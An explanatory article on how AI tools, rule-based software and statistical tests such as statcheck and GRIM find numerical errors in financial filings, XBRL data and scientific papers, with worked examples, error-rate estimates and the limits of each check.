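# AI Auditing of Quantitative Claims in Official Documents

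## What it means to check a number in an official document

AI auditing of quantitative claims is the use of AI systems to look for wrong numbers in official documents such as company filings, bills, government budgets and scientific papers. Ordinary software has long done part of this work with fixed rules, such as checking that a column adds up to its printed total. The newer tool is the language model, an AI system trained on text that can read a document and answer in words. A user can give it a long filing and ask for every place where two statements conflict, without first writing a rule for each kind of conflict. The model returns a list of flags, which are reports of possible errors and are sometimes mistaken.

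Checking a number can mean checking whether it agrees with the rest of the document, whether it agrees with its source (such as a ledger, a register or a set of survey answers), or whether it supports the conclusion the writer draws from it. A checker that can do one of these may be unable to do another. Anyone with the document can try the first, but the second requires the source, and the third requires judgement about what follows from the number.

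### A total that does not match its rows

*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) includes a small example from FIND, the paper's collection of documents in which financial experts planted errors to test language models. The example is a table of autumn enrolment from a US school district's bond disclosure, the document that a public body files for investors when it borrows. The version below puts the latest year first and adds a final row of sums.

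| School level | 2022–23 | 2021–22 | 2020–21 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-K | 201 | 204 | 176 | 180 |
| Elementary (K–3) | 1,400 | 1,419 | 1,431 | 1,507 |
| Middle (4–6) | 1,131 | 1,114 | 1,103 | 1,174 |
| Junior high (7–8) | 752 | 803 | 820 | 838 |
| High school (9–12) | 1,610 | 1,563 | 1,517 | 1,509 |
| Printed total | 5,094 | 5,103 | 5,047 | 5,155 |
| Sum of the five rows | 5,094 | 5,103 | 5,047 | 5,208 |

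Three of the columns add up exactly. In the 2019–20 column, the rows add up to 53 more than the printed total, so at least one of its six figures is wrong.

Addition cannot show which number is wrong. The total may be 53 too low, or one of the rows may be 53 too high. The later years make an error in the Pre-K row less likely, since a corrected figure of 127 would look odd beside 176, 204 and 201. But a high school figure of 1,456 would fit before 1,517, 1,563 and 1,610, and an elementary figure of 1,454 would fit just as well before 1,431. Only the district's enrolment records could show which figure is the error. Because a fix often depends on information from outside the document, Lovering and colleagues ask models to find inconsistencies but not to fix them.

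The sentence above the table, as the researchers reproduce it, also refers to figures for five school years, but only four columns follow. That may be another error, or the researchers may have cut a column to fit the page. A checker cannot tell which from the printed table alone.

The enrolment column is a case of numerical inconsistency, in which two or more numbers in a document, or a number and a statement about it, cannot all be right. The most familiar kind is a total that doesn't match the sum of its parts, but some inconsistencies involve no addition. In another example from FIND, a municipality's "free cash" for 2023 is $32,813,163 in the text and $38,813,163 in the table. The two figures differ by one digit, which amounts to $6 million. In a computer science paper, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, flagged an average of 63.66 printed beside the two scores it combined, 43.24 and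 48.07. This average is impossible because it is higher than both scores. Rounding, however, produces mismatches that are not errors. For example, three equal shares of a budget, each rounded to 33 percent, add up to 99 percent.

### Numbers that agree with each other and are still wrong

A factual error is a number that does not match the world or its source, even if the document is internally consistent. Suppose a clerk in the same school district had typed 1,456 for the high school instead of 1,509 and let a spreadsheet calculate the total. The spreadsheet would have produced 5,155, which matches the column but is 53 pupils too low. Rereading the document would not reveal the mistake, because the total would include it, so someone would have to check the enrolment register.

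Suppose the disclosure also said that enrolment had held steady since 2019–20, so the district would need as many elementary classrooms as before. The printed totals did hold fairly steady, falling by about 1 percent. But elementary enrolment fell by 7 percent over the same years, from 1,507 to 1,400, while high school enrolment grew. The classroom forecast does not contradict the table, because it might still come true, but the total does not support it. This imagined disclosure would pass an arithmetic check on every column despite containing a factual error and a bad inference.

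A table can also match its source and still not add up, as when a clerk accurately copies a register that contains an addition error.

In real documents, it can be hard to tell a contradiction from a weak conclusion. GPT-5 flagged a passage in an old book on prices, which said that retail prices in September 1919 "tended to be lower" than an index would predict, except for those of hog products, wheat and potatoes. The accompanying table listed corn meal at 6.7 cents a pound, above the predicted 5.5. Lovering and colleagues count this as a real inconsistency, but one could argue that "tended" allows for an exception or two.

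FIND covers only errors that a reader can detect within a single document, so a model could score perfectly on it and still be unable to catch the clerk's 1,456.

### When an error matters

Fifty-three pupils are about 1 percent of the district's enrolment, and a bond buyer might reasonably not care. A material error is one large or important enough to change what a reasonable reader would decide. This idea is central to financial reporting, and the standard American guidance on it is *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The bulletin is the SEC staff's interpretation, not a formal rule, but accountants still use it. For example, *Year-end toolkit*, a podcast episode from the accounting firm PwC, reviews the bulletin's fundamentals for people closing their books.

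The staff began with a hypothetical case. A company and its auditor discover misstatements that together raise net income and earnings per share by 4 percent, or two cents a share. No single item is off by more than 5 percent, so they decide the errors are immaterial and leave them in. The staff rejected this reasoning. It accepted a 5 percent rule of thumb as a first step, but said that "exclusive reliance" on any numerical threshold has no basis in law or in the accounting literature.

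In this case, if two cents is 4 percent of earnings, the company earned 50 cents a share and reported 52. If analysts had expected 51, the error would have hidden the company's failure to meet their expectations. That is one of the circumstances on the staff's list that can make a small error material. Others are turning a loss into a profit, affecting compliance with the terms of a loan, raising managers' bonuses and concealing an unlawful transaction. The list is based on a legal test, which asks whether a reasonable investor would have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. A percentage captures only part of that mix.

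The staff also objected to fixed thresholds because people exploit them. If any misstatement under 5 percent were automatically immaterial, managers could overstate earnings by just under 5 percent whenever it suited them.

Errors that cancel out can still be material. If a company overstates revenue and expenses by the same amount, it reports the right profit and its income statement adds up, but SEC staff still regard the statements as misleading if the revenue error is material. Small errors can also become material together, so an auditor has to keep a running list of them and may leave out only those that are "clearly trivial". In December 2026 the staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, issued guidance on that phrase. *PCAOB issues guidance on auditors’ treatment of misstatements* (Jha, 2026) reports that "clearly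 trivial" refers to matters on a smaller scale than "not material". Some misstatements above a numerical cut-off may still be clearly trivial, depending on their nature and how they arose.

A language model can report that a column is off by 53, but whether the error matters depends on facts that may not be in the document, such as a hypothetical state grant paid only to districts with more than 5,200 pupils. Most of the errors that models found in the FIND research were small, and in the computer science papers none changed a conclusion. But the financial experts whom Lovering and colleagues interviewed stressed that even simple inconsistencies can bring significant monetary penalties.

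### Four measures of a checker

Comparing checkers requires counting their hits, misses and false alarms. Suppose that 20 out of 100 documents contain one error each, and that a checker flags 24 of the 100. For simplicity, assume that it raises one flag in each of those 24 documents, and that the flag points to the error if there is one.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 16 | 4 | 20 |
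| Contains no error | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| All | 24 | 76 | 100 |

- Recall is the share of real errors that the checker finds: 16 of 20, or 80 percent.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors: 16 of 24, or 67 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of error-free documents that it flags: 8 of 80, or 10 percent.
- The base rate is the share of documents that contain an error before anyone runs a check: 20 of 100, or 20 percent.

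Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse. Here the checker flags only one clean document in ten, yet a third of its flags are false alarms, because clean documents are much more common than faulty ones. If faulty documents were rarer, precision would be even lower, though the checker would be no worse. Of the 76 documents without a flag, 4 contain an error, and nothing in the checker's results distinguishes them from the other 72.

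Precision also depends on what the graders accept as a real error. In the FIND paper, precision is the share of flags that graders judged to be inconsistencies, including natural errors made by a document's own authors. Lovering's *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2025), a summary of the research on his personal website, puts GPT-5's precision at 53 percent but defines precision as the share of flags that exactly match the planted error. That definition cannot be right, because each document had one planted error and GPT-5 raised 2.6 flags per document on average. At most about 38 percent of the flags could have matched a planted error, unless several flags described the same one. The 53 percent figure makes sense under the paper's definition.

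### Who checks now, and why they cannot check everything

A company's own staff are the first to check its figures, but its management remains legally responsible for their accuracy. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, restated on 3 December 2026 that management cannot pass this responsibility to a technology supplier when the company uses AI in financial reporting, according to a Chinese news brief, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026).

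Experts told Lovering and colleagues that checking the tables in one financial report for consistency took four hours on average, and that large teams spend weeks on a single 10-K, the annual report that a US public company files with the SEC. At four hours per report, one person would need about two working years to check the tables in a thousand reports. GPT-5 took about a minute and a half per document in the FIND tests, or 25 hours for a thousand, but these times don't show how many errors it missed.

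Outside auditors look for material misstatements rather than every wrong digit. They have traditionally tested samples of a company's transactions, but that is beginning to change. A speaker at the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025) described audit firms using AI tools to assess complete populations of journal entries, the individual bookkeeping records behind the accounts. Even with every entry covered, the ledger can still include a sale that never took place.

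Regulators see even less. SEC staff review filings and send companies comment letters with questions. Fewer companies received one in the year that EY (2025) reviewed. The letters most often concerned management's discussion of results and profit measures that depart from standard accounting, which are more about presentation than arithmetic. The PCAOB, which inspects audit firms, saw audit quality improve in 2025 across a broad range of the firms it inspected, according to *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026). Its 2026 budget is $37.6 million, or 9.4 percent, lower than the previous year's (Center for Audit Quality, 2026).

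Outside finance, fewer people check the numbers, and they follow looser routines. Legislative drafters, the lawyers who turn policy decisions into the text of a bill, check its amounts and cross-references, often while the bill is still changing. Peer reviewers, the researchers who assess a paper before a journal accepts it, are usually unpaid and often never see the data behind the tables.

AI researchers study the general problem under the name scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise more work, or harder work, than they could check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described it as making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026)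 likewise attributes the difficulty to speed and expertise.

Internal checks on official documents are difficult mostly because there are so many to do. Adding five enrolment figures is easy, but nobody can do it for every table in every filing. It is natural to have the model search for inconsistencies and a person confirm them, since they are often "hard to find but easy to verify", as Lovering and colleagues put it. Confirming the 53 missing pupils takes half a minute, whereas confirming a factual error may mean requesting records that the reader has no right to see. A person who only confirms what the model flags will also miss any error the model misses.

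## How often financial filings contain numerical errors

If only 3 of the 100 documents in the earlier example had contained an error, about four in five of the checker's flags would have been false alarms, instead of one in three. So anyone running a checker on company filings needs to know how often filings are wrong. Published error rates range from about 3 percent of companies a year to roughly two and a half errors per company per quarter, largely because they measure different things. Some are based on accounts so wrong that the company had to withdraw them. Others are based on figures that don't agree with each other, or on mistakes in the machine-readable version of figures that may be correct in print.

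### Restatements

A company that discovers a material error in accounts it has already published must file a notice under Item 4.02 of the SEC's Form 8-K telling investors to stop relying on them. It must then issue corrected accounts, which accountants call a "Big R" restatement. In a "little r" restatement, the company corrects a less serious error when it next reports the old figures.

About 3 percent of companies a year had a Big R restatement from 2005 to 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025). The PCAOB's staff took the figures from Audit Analytics, a commercial database, and generally left out investment funds and employee benefit plans. They also left out a wave of restatements by SPACs, shell companies that raise money to buy a private business. In 2021, SEC staff issued a statement on how SPACs should account for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set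 price. SPAC-related restatements numbered more than 1,000 that year and 13 in 2025, according to Ideagen's *Financial restatements report*.

Ideagen, which owns Audit Analytics, counted 391 restatements in 2025, down 18 percent from 477 the year before and the second-lowest total in 20 years. This is a count of restatements, not the share of companies that restated, so it can't be used to update the 3 percent figure for 2025, but it gives no sign that the share rose.

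Most of these errors would be hard to find by checking arithmetic. Problems with classifying debt and equity appeared in 27 percent of the 2025 restatements, and problems with recognising revenue in 14 percent. A company's balance sheet still balances if it records a warrant as equity when it should be a liability, and its income statement still adds up if it records next year's sale this year. A careful reader might notice that the warrant terms described in a footnote don't fit the warrant's classification, but the evidence about a sale is usually in a contract or a ledger.

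### Slips in the printed report

Companies don't normally restate their accounts over a small error, such as a slightly wrong row in a footnote table, so there is little public record of these errors and good rates are hard to find. In the FIND research, GPT-5 found about one previously undiscovered inconsistency per document. In another collection, 50 real Chinese financial documents contained 187 errors of all kinds. Researchers assembled both collections to test models, not to estimate a rate for all filings.

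The closest figure to a general error rate is several years old. *Quarterly XBRL-based Public Company Financial Report Quality Measurement (March 2019)* (2019) tested 5,716 reports against basic accounting relations, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity. It found that 89.1 percent met all of them, while the other 623 reports contained 962 errors. It also put the number of consistent reports at 5,063, which is 30 too few to match the total. This is probably a typo for 5,093, which fits both the total and the percentage.

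Even with that corrected, 11 percent is a poor estimate of how often printed accounts fail to add up. The test used the machine-readable data, so a balance sheet that balances on the page could still fail. Results also varied by filing agent, the firm that prepares and submits a company's filings. Every report from one agent passed, and another agent had a single failure. The bookkeeping of an agent's clients is unlikely to be that uniform, so many failures probably arose when someone converted the accounts to machine-readable form. But the test covered only high-level figures, so it would have missed a number that differed between a paragraph and a footnote table.

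### Errors in the machine-readable version

The machine-readable data is in XBRL, a format in which each figure in a filing carries a tag that software can read. In 2009 the SEC adopted rules requiring it for financial statements. Pfizer's annual report of February 2018 contained 3,622 tagged items, including text as well as numbers, according to XBRL US (2019), the American consortium that promotes the format. Companies used to file the tagged data as a separate exhibit. They now prepare a single document for people and software, according to the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026). The tagged value can still differ from the printed one, because the file records the sign and scale separately from the digits on the page.

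In a July 2025 notice, reproduced by XBRL US (2025), SEC staff warned companies about errors in public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. One company had reported a float of $78 million on the page but $78 in XBRL. The staff had published a reminder about the same scaling problem in 2019. Other companies had printed the correct valuation date, the last business day of their second fiscal quarter, but tagged the value with the year-end date. The staff did not say how many filings had these errors.

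Public float helps determine which companies qualify for the SEC's lighter reporting rules. The limit is generally $250 million, or $700 million for companies with low revenue. A program that sorted companies by their tagged float would happen to classify the company that tagged $78 million as $78 correctly, because both figures are under the limit. If a company made the same error with a float of $780 million, the program would misclassify it.

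Filings other than annual reports are also affected. The SEC's announcements include a notice titled *Form 1-A Disclosure Inconsistencies*, about the form that companies file for smaller public offerings exempt from full registration.

### How a rule catches a wrong sign

The fullest counts of XBRL errors come from XBRL US's Data Quality Committee, which has published free rules since 2015 that software can run on any filing. By March 2025 it had published 160 rules, of which 148 were in force, according to XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee Joint Meeting with SEC Staff* (2025). Many are simple, such as one that flags an error if one of two related share figures is more than 100 times the other. XBRL files store percentages as decimals, with 45 percent as 0.45, so another rule flags any percentage stored as a number greater than 10, or 1,000 percent.

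Sign errors occur because accountants and XBRL use signs differently. A cash flow statement usually shows interest paid as a negative number, since it reduces cash. But the XBRL tag means the amount of interest paid, so the tagged value should be positive. XBRL International's *ESEF errors and common pitfalls*, a guide to the European version of the format, gives tagging interest paid as negative as an example of an incorrect sign, and notes that a negative tax expense would mean tax income.

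The committee's Negative Values rule looks for such mistakes. In the example that XBRL US gives, a company has tagged its accrued liabilities, which are costs it has incurred but not yet paid, as -400,000. The software then works through these steps:

1. It finds the tag for accrued liabilities on a list of items that should not be negative.
2. It compares the value with zero. Since -400,000 is lower, it continues.
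3. It looks for an exception. When a corporate group combines its subsidiaries' accounts, it subtracts what they owe each other, so a liability labelled as an elimination can properly be negative. The example has no such label.
4. It displays the tag, value, date and currency, with the message "This element should not have a negative value."

The company can then correct the sign before it files. If someone had typed 40,000 instead of 400,000, the rule would not have flagged the error.

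In *XBRL US Data Quality Committee*, Pryde, the president of XBRL US, says that most of the work of writing a rule goes into the exceptions, which usually make up about 70 percent of it. Pryde also describes testing each draft on a large sample of filings and having filing agents review the results. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting standards, approves some of the rules for use in EDGAR, the SEC's filing system. EDGAR used 60 of them in 2025, and the FASB planned to add 30 more for 2026.

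A company that breaks one of these rules gets a warning but can still file. However, since 16 March 2026, EDGAR has suspended filings with incorrect or incomplete SEC fee data.

### Counts and trends

XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee Joint Meeting with SEC Staff* (2024) has the most recent detailed counts, which cover the first half of 2024. These five rules flagged the most errors.

| Rule | What it finds | Errors, January–June 2024 |
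|---|---|---|
| Basic and Diluted Extension Element | Wrong tags for earnings per share | 3,257 |
| Inappropriate Cash Flow Presentation | Cash flow items presented wrongly | 2,542 |
| Sibling Child Relationships | Totals and parts linked wrongly, often because of a wrong tag | 2,213 |
| Incorrect Transition Elements Used | Misused tags for a change of accounting standard | 1,295 |
| Calculation check | Tagged parts that don't add up to the tagged total | 1,276 |

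The five rules accounted for 10,583 errors, over 35 percent of the total, so there were at most about 30,000 errors in the half-year. In 2019, XBRL US put the number of companies filing each quarter at 6,000. If that was still about right, companies averaged at most two and a half errors per quarter. This figure is rough, partly because the error count also includes other filings, such as the proxy statements that companies send to shareholders before a vote. The committee said it needed a better denominator and planned to count the filings that pass each rule as well as those that fail.

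The average also doesn't describe a typical company well. One service provider was responsible for most of the errors under the cash flow rule, so a single provider's practices can add well over a thousand errors to the count while many companies have none.

Only the last rule in the table tests addition, and a failure does not necessarily mean a number is wrong. Pryde lists three common causes of failures under a similar rule: a figure is wrong, the company left out the link that marks an item as part of the total, or a breakdown does not line up with the total above it.

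Errors under the first set of rules fell by 64 percent between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, according to XBRL US's *Success Builds Momentum to Enact Additional Rules and Improve Element Selection Process* (2016). XBRL US has an interest in showing that its rules work, and a comparison of two dates can't rule out other causes. But sign errors rose until mid-2015 and began to fall when the committee released its draft rules, which makes coincidence less likely. The decline then stalled from the third quarter of 2018 to the end of 2019. The committee reported that total errors were still declining in mid-2024, and that errors under a rule fell after EDGAR began to issue warnings for it. Filings under international accounting standards, for which EDGAR doesn't run the committee's rules, had the highest error rate. Some foreign companies may not know that the rules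 exist.

### Whether investors are worse off

If tagging errors misled investors, the effects might show up in the stock market. Foshag (2025), in *The Capital Market Effects of Machine-Readable Data Errors*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Tennessee, compared annual reports that broke the committee's rules with reports that did not. He found no evidence that errors increased information asymmetry (the advantage that better-informed traders have over others) or that share prices reflected information less efficiently.

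One possible explanation is that few investors use XBRL data. Foshag's further analyses gave more support to another, that rule violations are only weakly associated with a material loss of precision in the accounting information investors care about. This fits the 2024 counts, where most of the leading errors concerned tags and links. A company can use the wrong tag for earnings per share and still print the correct figure. Foshag concluded that investors would gain little from a regulatory effort to eliminate these errors.

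His result is a good reason not to treat a count of rule errors as a measure of how misleading filings are, but it doesn't show that every such error is harmless. Many trivial errors could mask the effect of a few serious ones. The study also can't measure the effect of errors that no rule covers, and it doesn't test whether a wrong number in the printed accounts misleads anyone.

Some investors may also be protected because others fix errors in the data before they use it. Pranav Ghai, the chief executive of the data company Calcbench, said in 2019 that his firm spent significant time fixing errors in XBRL filings. That work costs money even if share prices don't move. In their 2026 report to Congress, SEC staff justify automated checks partly by the time that a company saves for itself and the SEC when it corrects an error before filing. The errors could matter more as AI systems read more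 filings. Lugo reports in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* that these systems make fewer mistakes with XBRL than with plain text. But a system that saw only the tagged data would still take the $78 public float as correct.

### Why the true rates are probably higher

Restatement rates include only errors that someone has found. PCAOB staff found that 29 percent of companies with a Big R restatement had changed auditors in the year before, compared with 11 percent of companies in general. A new auditor may notice what the old one missed, but troubled companies may also be more likely both to lose their auditors and to have errors. If new auditors finding old errors explains even part of the difference, some companies that kept their auditors probably have material errors that nobody has found. The SPAC restatements show more clearly that the rate can miss errors,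 because more than 1,000 of them followed a single staff statement about warrants, and the rate had not included those accounts until then.

Counts of XBRL errors also depend on which rules exist. The number of sign errors appeared to rise in early 2017 because the committee had added more rules about signs. Its rule for scaling errors in public float took effect on 15 December 2025, according to XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee October 15, 2025 Meeting Notes* (2025), six years after the SEC's first reminder. A rule for wrong signs in the statement of shareholders' equity took effect in April 2025. In September 2024 the rules covered 10 of the 14 problems that SEC staff had raised in their published reminders. Companies create custom tags when they can't find a suitable standard one. These made up 17 percent of all tags in 2024, and a rule that looks for a standard tag by name will miss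 them.

False alarms inflate the error counts. In October 2025 the committee corrected a rule that had produced false positives involving classes of stock. Such cases are probably less common than errors that no rule covers, because each rule is tested extensively. The committee is still extending its rules to cover more errors, and met on 7 October 2026 to approve version 31.

The committee deliberately leaves some errors without a rule. Before writing one, it asks whether many companies make the same error, because a mistake in a single filing may not be worth the effort. An example of such a mistake is the municipality whose text and table gave free cash amounts that differed by one digit. A test of signs or scale would accept either amount, because both are positive and plausible in size.

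## Statistical errors in scientific papers and the arithmetic tests that find them

Many of the numbers in scientific papers can be checked against each other because a formula connects them. Researchers have written programs that do this and have run them on tens of thousands of papers. In psychology and linguistics, about half of the papers that the programs could check contained an inconsistency, and about one in eight contained an error that changed whether a result counted as statistically significant.

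### Recomputing a p-value

Experimental papers often support their claims with a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers usually call a result significant if p is below .05. The p-value can be calculated from two other numbers that papers often print beside it, the test statistic and the degrees of freedom. The test statistic compares the size of an effect with the noise in the data. The degrees of freedom depend on the amount of data, and in a simple comparison of two groups they equal the number of people minus two.

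A free program called statcheck, written by Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten, recalculates p-values from these numbers. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe four steps:

1. The program converts an article from PDF or HTML into plain text.
2. It searches the text for results in the style of the American Psychological Association (APA), such as "t(37) = −4.93, p < .001", where t is the type of test and 37 the degrees of freedom.
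3. It calculates p from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom.
4. It compares this p-value with the printed one and flags any mismatch. If the two values fall on opposite sides of .05, it marks the mismatch as a more serious error, which some researchers call a decision inconsistency.

Suppose a paper compares two groups of 15 people and reports t(28) = 1.90, p = .04. A t of 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about .068. The reported t is rounded, so its exact value could be anywhere from 1.895 to 1.905, which puts p between about .067 and .069. Every value in that range rounds to .07 rather than the reported .04, so statcheck flags the result. The error is also a decision inconsistency, because the reported p-value is significant and the recalculated one is not.

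As with the school enrolment table, the check can't show which number is wrong. If the p-value of .04 is right, t should be about 2.15. The degrees of freedom can't be the only mistake, because a t of 1.90 gives a p-value of at least .057 however many people take part. The test may also have been one-sided, which means it looked for an effect only in the predicted direction, and this halves the p-value. The result would then be significant, but p would be .034, which rounds to .03 rather than the printed .04.

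Rounding can also explain an apparent error. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of t(28) = 2.0, p < .05. The recalculated p-value is .055, which seems to contradict the reported p < .05. But the t-value could have been rounded from 2.05, which gives a p-value of .0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

### What statcheck misses and what it flags wrongly

statcheck skips most results in tables, and any result with another number, such as an effect size, between the test statistic and the p-value. To measure how much it missed, Nuijten and colleagues compared it with an earlier study in which one of them, Jelte Wicherts, and two other researchers had checked 49 articles by hand. It read 67.5 percent of the 1,148 results that Wicherts's team had extracted.

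Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested statcheck on 187 short made-up results. It failed to read results with a semicolon in place of a comma, degrees of freedom in square brackets, or a comma in a number above a thousand. It also mistook some statistics for others. When Böschen used each upper- and lower-case letter as the name of a test, statcheck read 46 of the 52 results and treated 43 of them as chi-square tests, a common test for counts. It made the same mistake with R², a measure of how well a model fits that papers often report. Böschen concluded that nobody should use statcheck as a spell checker for statistics.

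Nuijten replied in January 2025 with *Statcheck does what it is designed to do*. According to *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies*, a blog post by researchers who tried the program on a small set of papers, she acknowledges that it doesn't reliably extract all test results. The two sides agree on much of what it can't read but disagree about whether it is still useful. These gaps may matter little for an author who writes in strict APA style. For anyone else, a report with no flags could mean that the program found no errors or that it read hardly any of the results.

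The dispute about false alarms started earlier, when Schmidt pointed out in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) that statcheck can't handle corrected p-values. A researcher who runs many tests is likely to get a significant result by luck, so some researchers multiply each p-value by the number of tests, which is called a Bonferroni correction. Suppose a paper reports t(28) = 2.47, p = .10, after correcting for five tests. The paper is right, because the uncorrected p-value is .02 and five times that is .10. But statcheck recalculates the p-value as .02 and reports a decision inconsistency.

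Nuijten and colleagues had expected statistical corrections to be rare, because only 96 of their 30,717 articles contained the word "Bonferroni". The German Psychological Society was also worried that nobody knew how often statcheck was wrong, and the program's developers answered in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016). In a longer study, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), they conceded that corrections were more common than they had first estimated, but found that corrections did not explain the high error rates. They put statcheck's recall at between 85.3 and 100 percent, depending on the settings and assumptions, and found that it wrongly flagged at most 4 percent of correct results.

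Using the same study's data, Schmidt put the recall at 52 percent. Much of the gap comes from results that statcheck never read. It read 61.2 percent of them, according to *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University (Pleunes, 2025). If it catches 85.3 percent of the errors in the results it reads, and errors are equally common in the rest, it catches 52 percent of all errors. A journal editor who wants to know how many errors statcheck will miss needs Schmidt's figure, because the developers' figure measures only how well statcheck judges the results it has read.

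The comparison with hand checking also gives a rough idea of statcheck's precision. statcheck flagged 56 results, including 11 that the hand checkers had accepted because the authors had corrected their p-values. The hand checkers also accepted another 11 that were printed as p = .000. A p-value can't be exactly zero, so these are strictly errors, though harmless. At most 80 percent of the flags were right if these results count as errors, and at most 61 percent if they don't.

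statcheck's treatment of one-sided tests can hide errors instead. If an article contains "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" anywhere in its text, the program accepts any result that would be correct for a one-sided test. The word may refer to a different test, so a wrong p-value for a two-sided test can pass.

For these reasons, some users treat statcheck's output as a list of possible errors to check. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) calls the program useful but manual cross-checking crucial. A language model might solve the problem of reading results from papers. Pleunes had one extract the results before a script recalculated the p-values. In articles whose web version contained all their results, this method found 98.4 percent of the results. Its accuracy was between 97 and 99 percent, about the same as statcheck's. The model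 only had to find and copy the numbers, a much smaller task than checking a whole paper for mistakes.

### Means that cannot exist

Nick Brown and James Heathers devised another check, the GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) test, for averages of whole-number answers, such as ratings from 1 to 5. These answers add up to a whole number, so the reported average multiplied by the number of people must equal a whole number, within rounding error.

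Suppose a paper reports that 25 people gave whole-number ratings with an average of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number. Multiplying 3.47 by 25 gives 86.75, so the nearest possible totals are 86 and 87. But 86/25 is 3.44 and 87/25 is 3.48, so 25 whole-number ratings can't have an average that rounds to 3.47.

The GRIM test gets weaker as samples grow. With 25 people, means move in steps of .04, so only 25 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur. If an error produced the ending at random, the test would catch it 75 percent of the time. It would catch half of such errors with 50 people and a tenth with 90. With 100 people or more, every ending is possible, and the test can no longer find an error. The limit is 10 people for means with one decimal and 1,000 for means with three, according to the commentary *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test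 in Forensic Metascience* (2026). Many studies have more than 100 participants, and APA guidelines call for two decimals, so GRIM can't check a large part of the literature.

Most false alarms arise when the checker makes a wrong assumption about the data. *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies* gives a mean age of 30.17 for two people as an example of an impossible value. It is impossible if both ages are in whole years. But the 2026 commentary warns that researchers sometimes calculate age from dates of birth, and people aged 30.00 and 30.34 have a mean age of 30.17.

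The commentary also describes a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic applied GRIM to the attractiveness scores and found several that looked impossible. The experimenters replied that each score combined two or three ratings per person, so the critic had divided by the wrong number, and some of the scores turned out to be possible. The 3.47 could be possible for the same reason. If each of the 25 people answered three questions, there would be 75 answers, and a total of 260 would give an average of 3.467, which rounds to 3.47.

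Even a genuine failure may have a mundane explanation. In a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, two groups of 40 had mean scores of 5.67 and 5.77 on a scale that should produce whole-number scores. Totals of 227 and 231 would give means of exactly 5.675 and 5.775, which round up to 5.68 and 5.78. The printed means fail the test, but they are what an author would get by cutting off the last digit instead of rounding. The journal later retracted the article after concerns about its data and p-values.

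A related test, GRIMMER, checks standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary. It relies on the squares of whole numbers also adding up to a whole number. Suppose ten people's whole-number ratings have a reported mean of 3.50 and a standard deviation of 1.20. Under the usual formula for a sample, the squares would have to add up to between 135.35 and 135.57, which is impossible because there is no whole number in that range. But the formula for a whole population divides by ten instead of nine, and under that formula the squares could add up to 137. The ratings 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, for example, have that sum of squares and match the reported mean and standard deviation. So GRIMMER can produce a false alarm if the checker assumes the wrong formula.

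### How many papers contain these errors

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles published in eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013, and it could read results in 16,695 of them. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics* (Etemady and Roettger, 2025) did the same for 13,065 articles from 13 journals and could check 6,268.

Economists usually put their results in tables, which statcheck can't read. Bruns, Herwartz and colleagues, in *Automated Interpretation of Statistical Tables to Assess Reporting Errors*, built a tool called DORIS to extract them. A typical table gives an estimated effect, its standard error (a measure of uncertainty) and stars that mark significance. An effect normally needs to be at least about twice its standard error to be significant, so stars would be wrong beside an effect of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.20, a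 ratio of 1.5. DORIS extracted 578,132 tests from 3,746 articles. In a sample of 3,068 tests, its false discovery rate, which normally means the share of flags that are wrong, was 1.2 percent.

Brown and Heathers checked means instead of significance tests. *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies* reports that they found 71 psychology papers with data suitable for GRIM, and that about half of these contained at least one impossible mean.

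| Study | Papers checked | Papers with any inconsistency | Papers with one that changes significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuijten and colleagues | 16,695 in psychology, 1985–2013 | 49.6% | 12.9% |
| Etemady and Roettger | 6,268 in linguistics, 2000–2023 | 49% | 12% |
| Bruns and colleagues | 3,677 in economics, 1998–2016 | Not given | 14.9%, main tests only |
| Brown and Heathers | 71 in psychology | About half | Not measured |

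The abstract by Bruns and colleagues gives the economics figure as 14.8 percent, but 547 of 3,677 articles rounds to 14.9 percent. Their figure may also include results that moved between significance levels, such as from 1 percent to 5 percent, but stayed significant. If so, it isn't directly comparable with the others.

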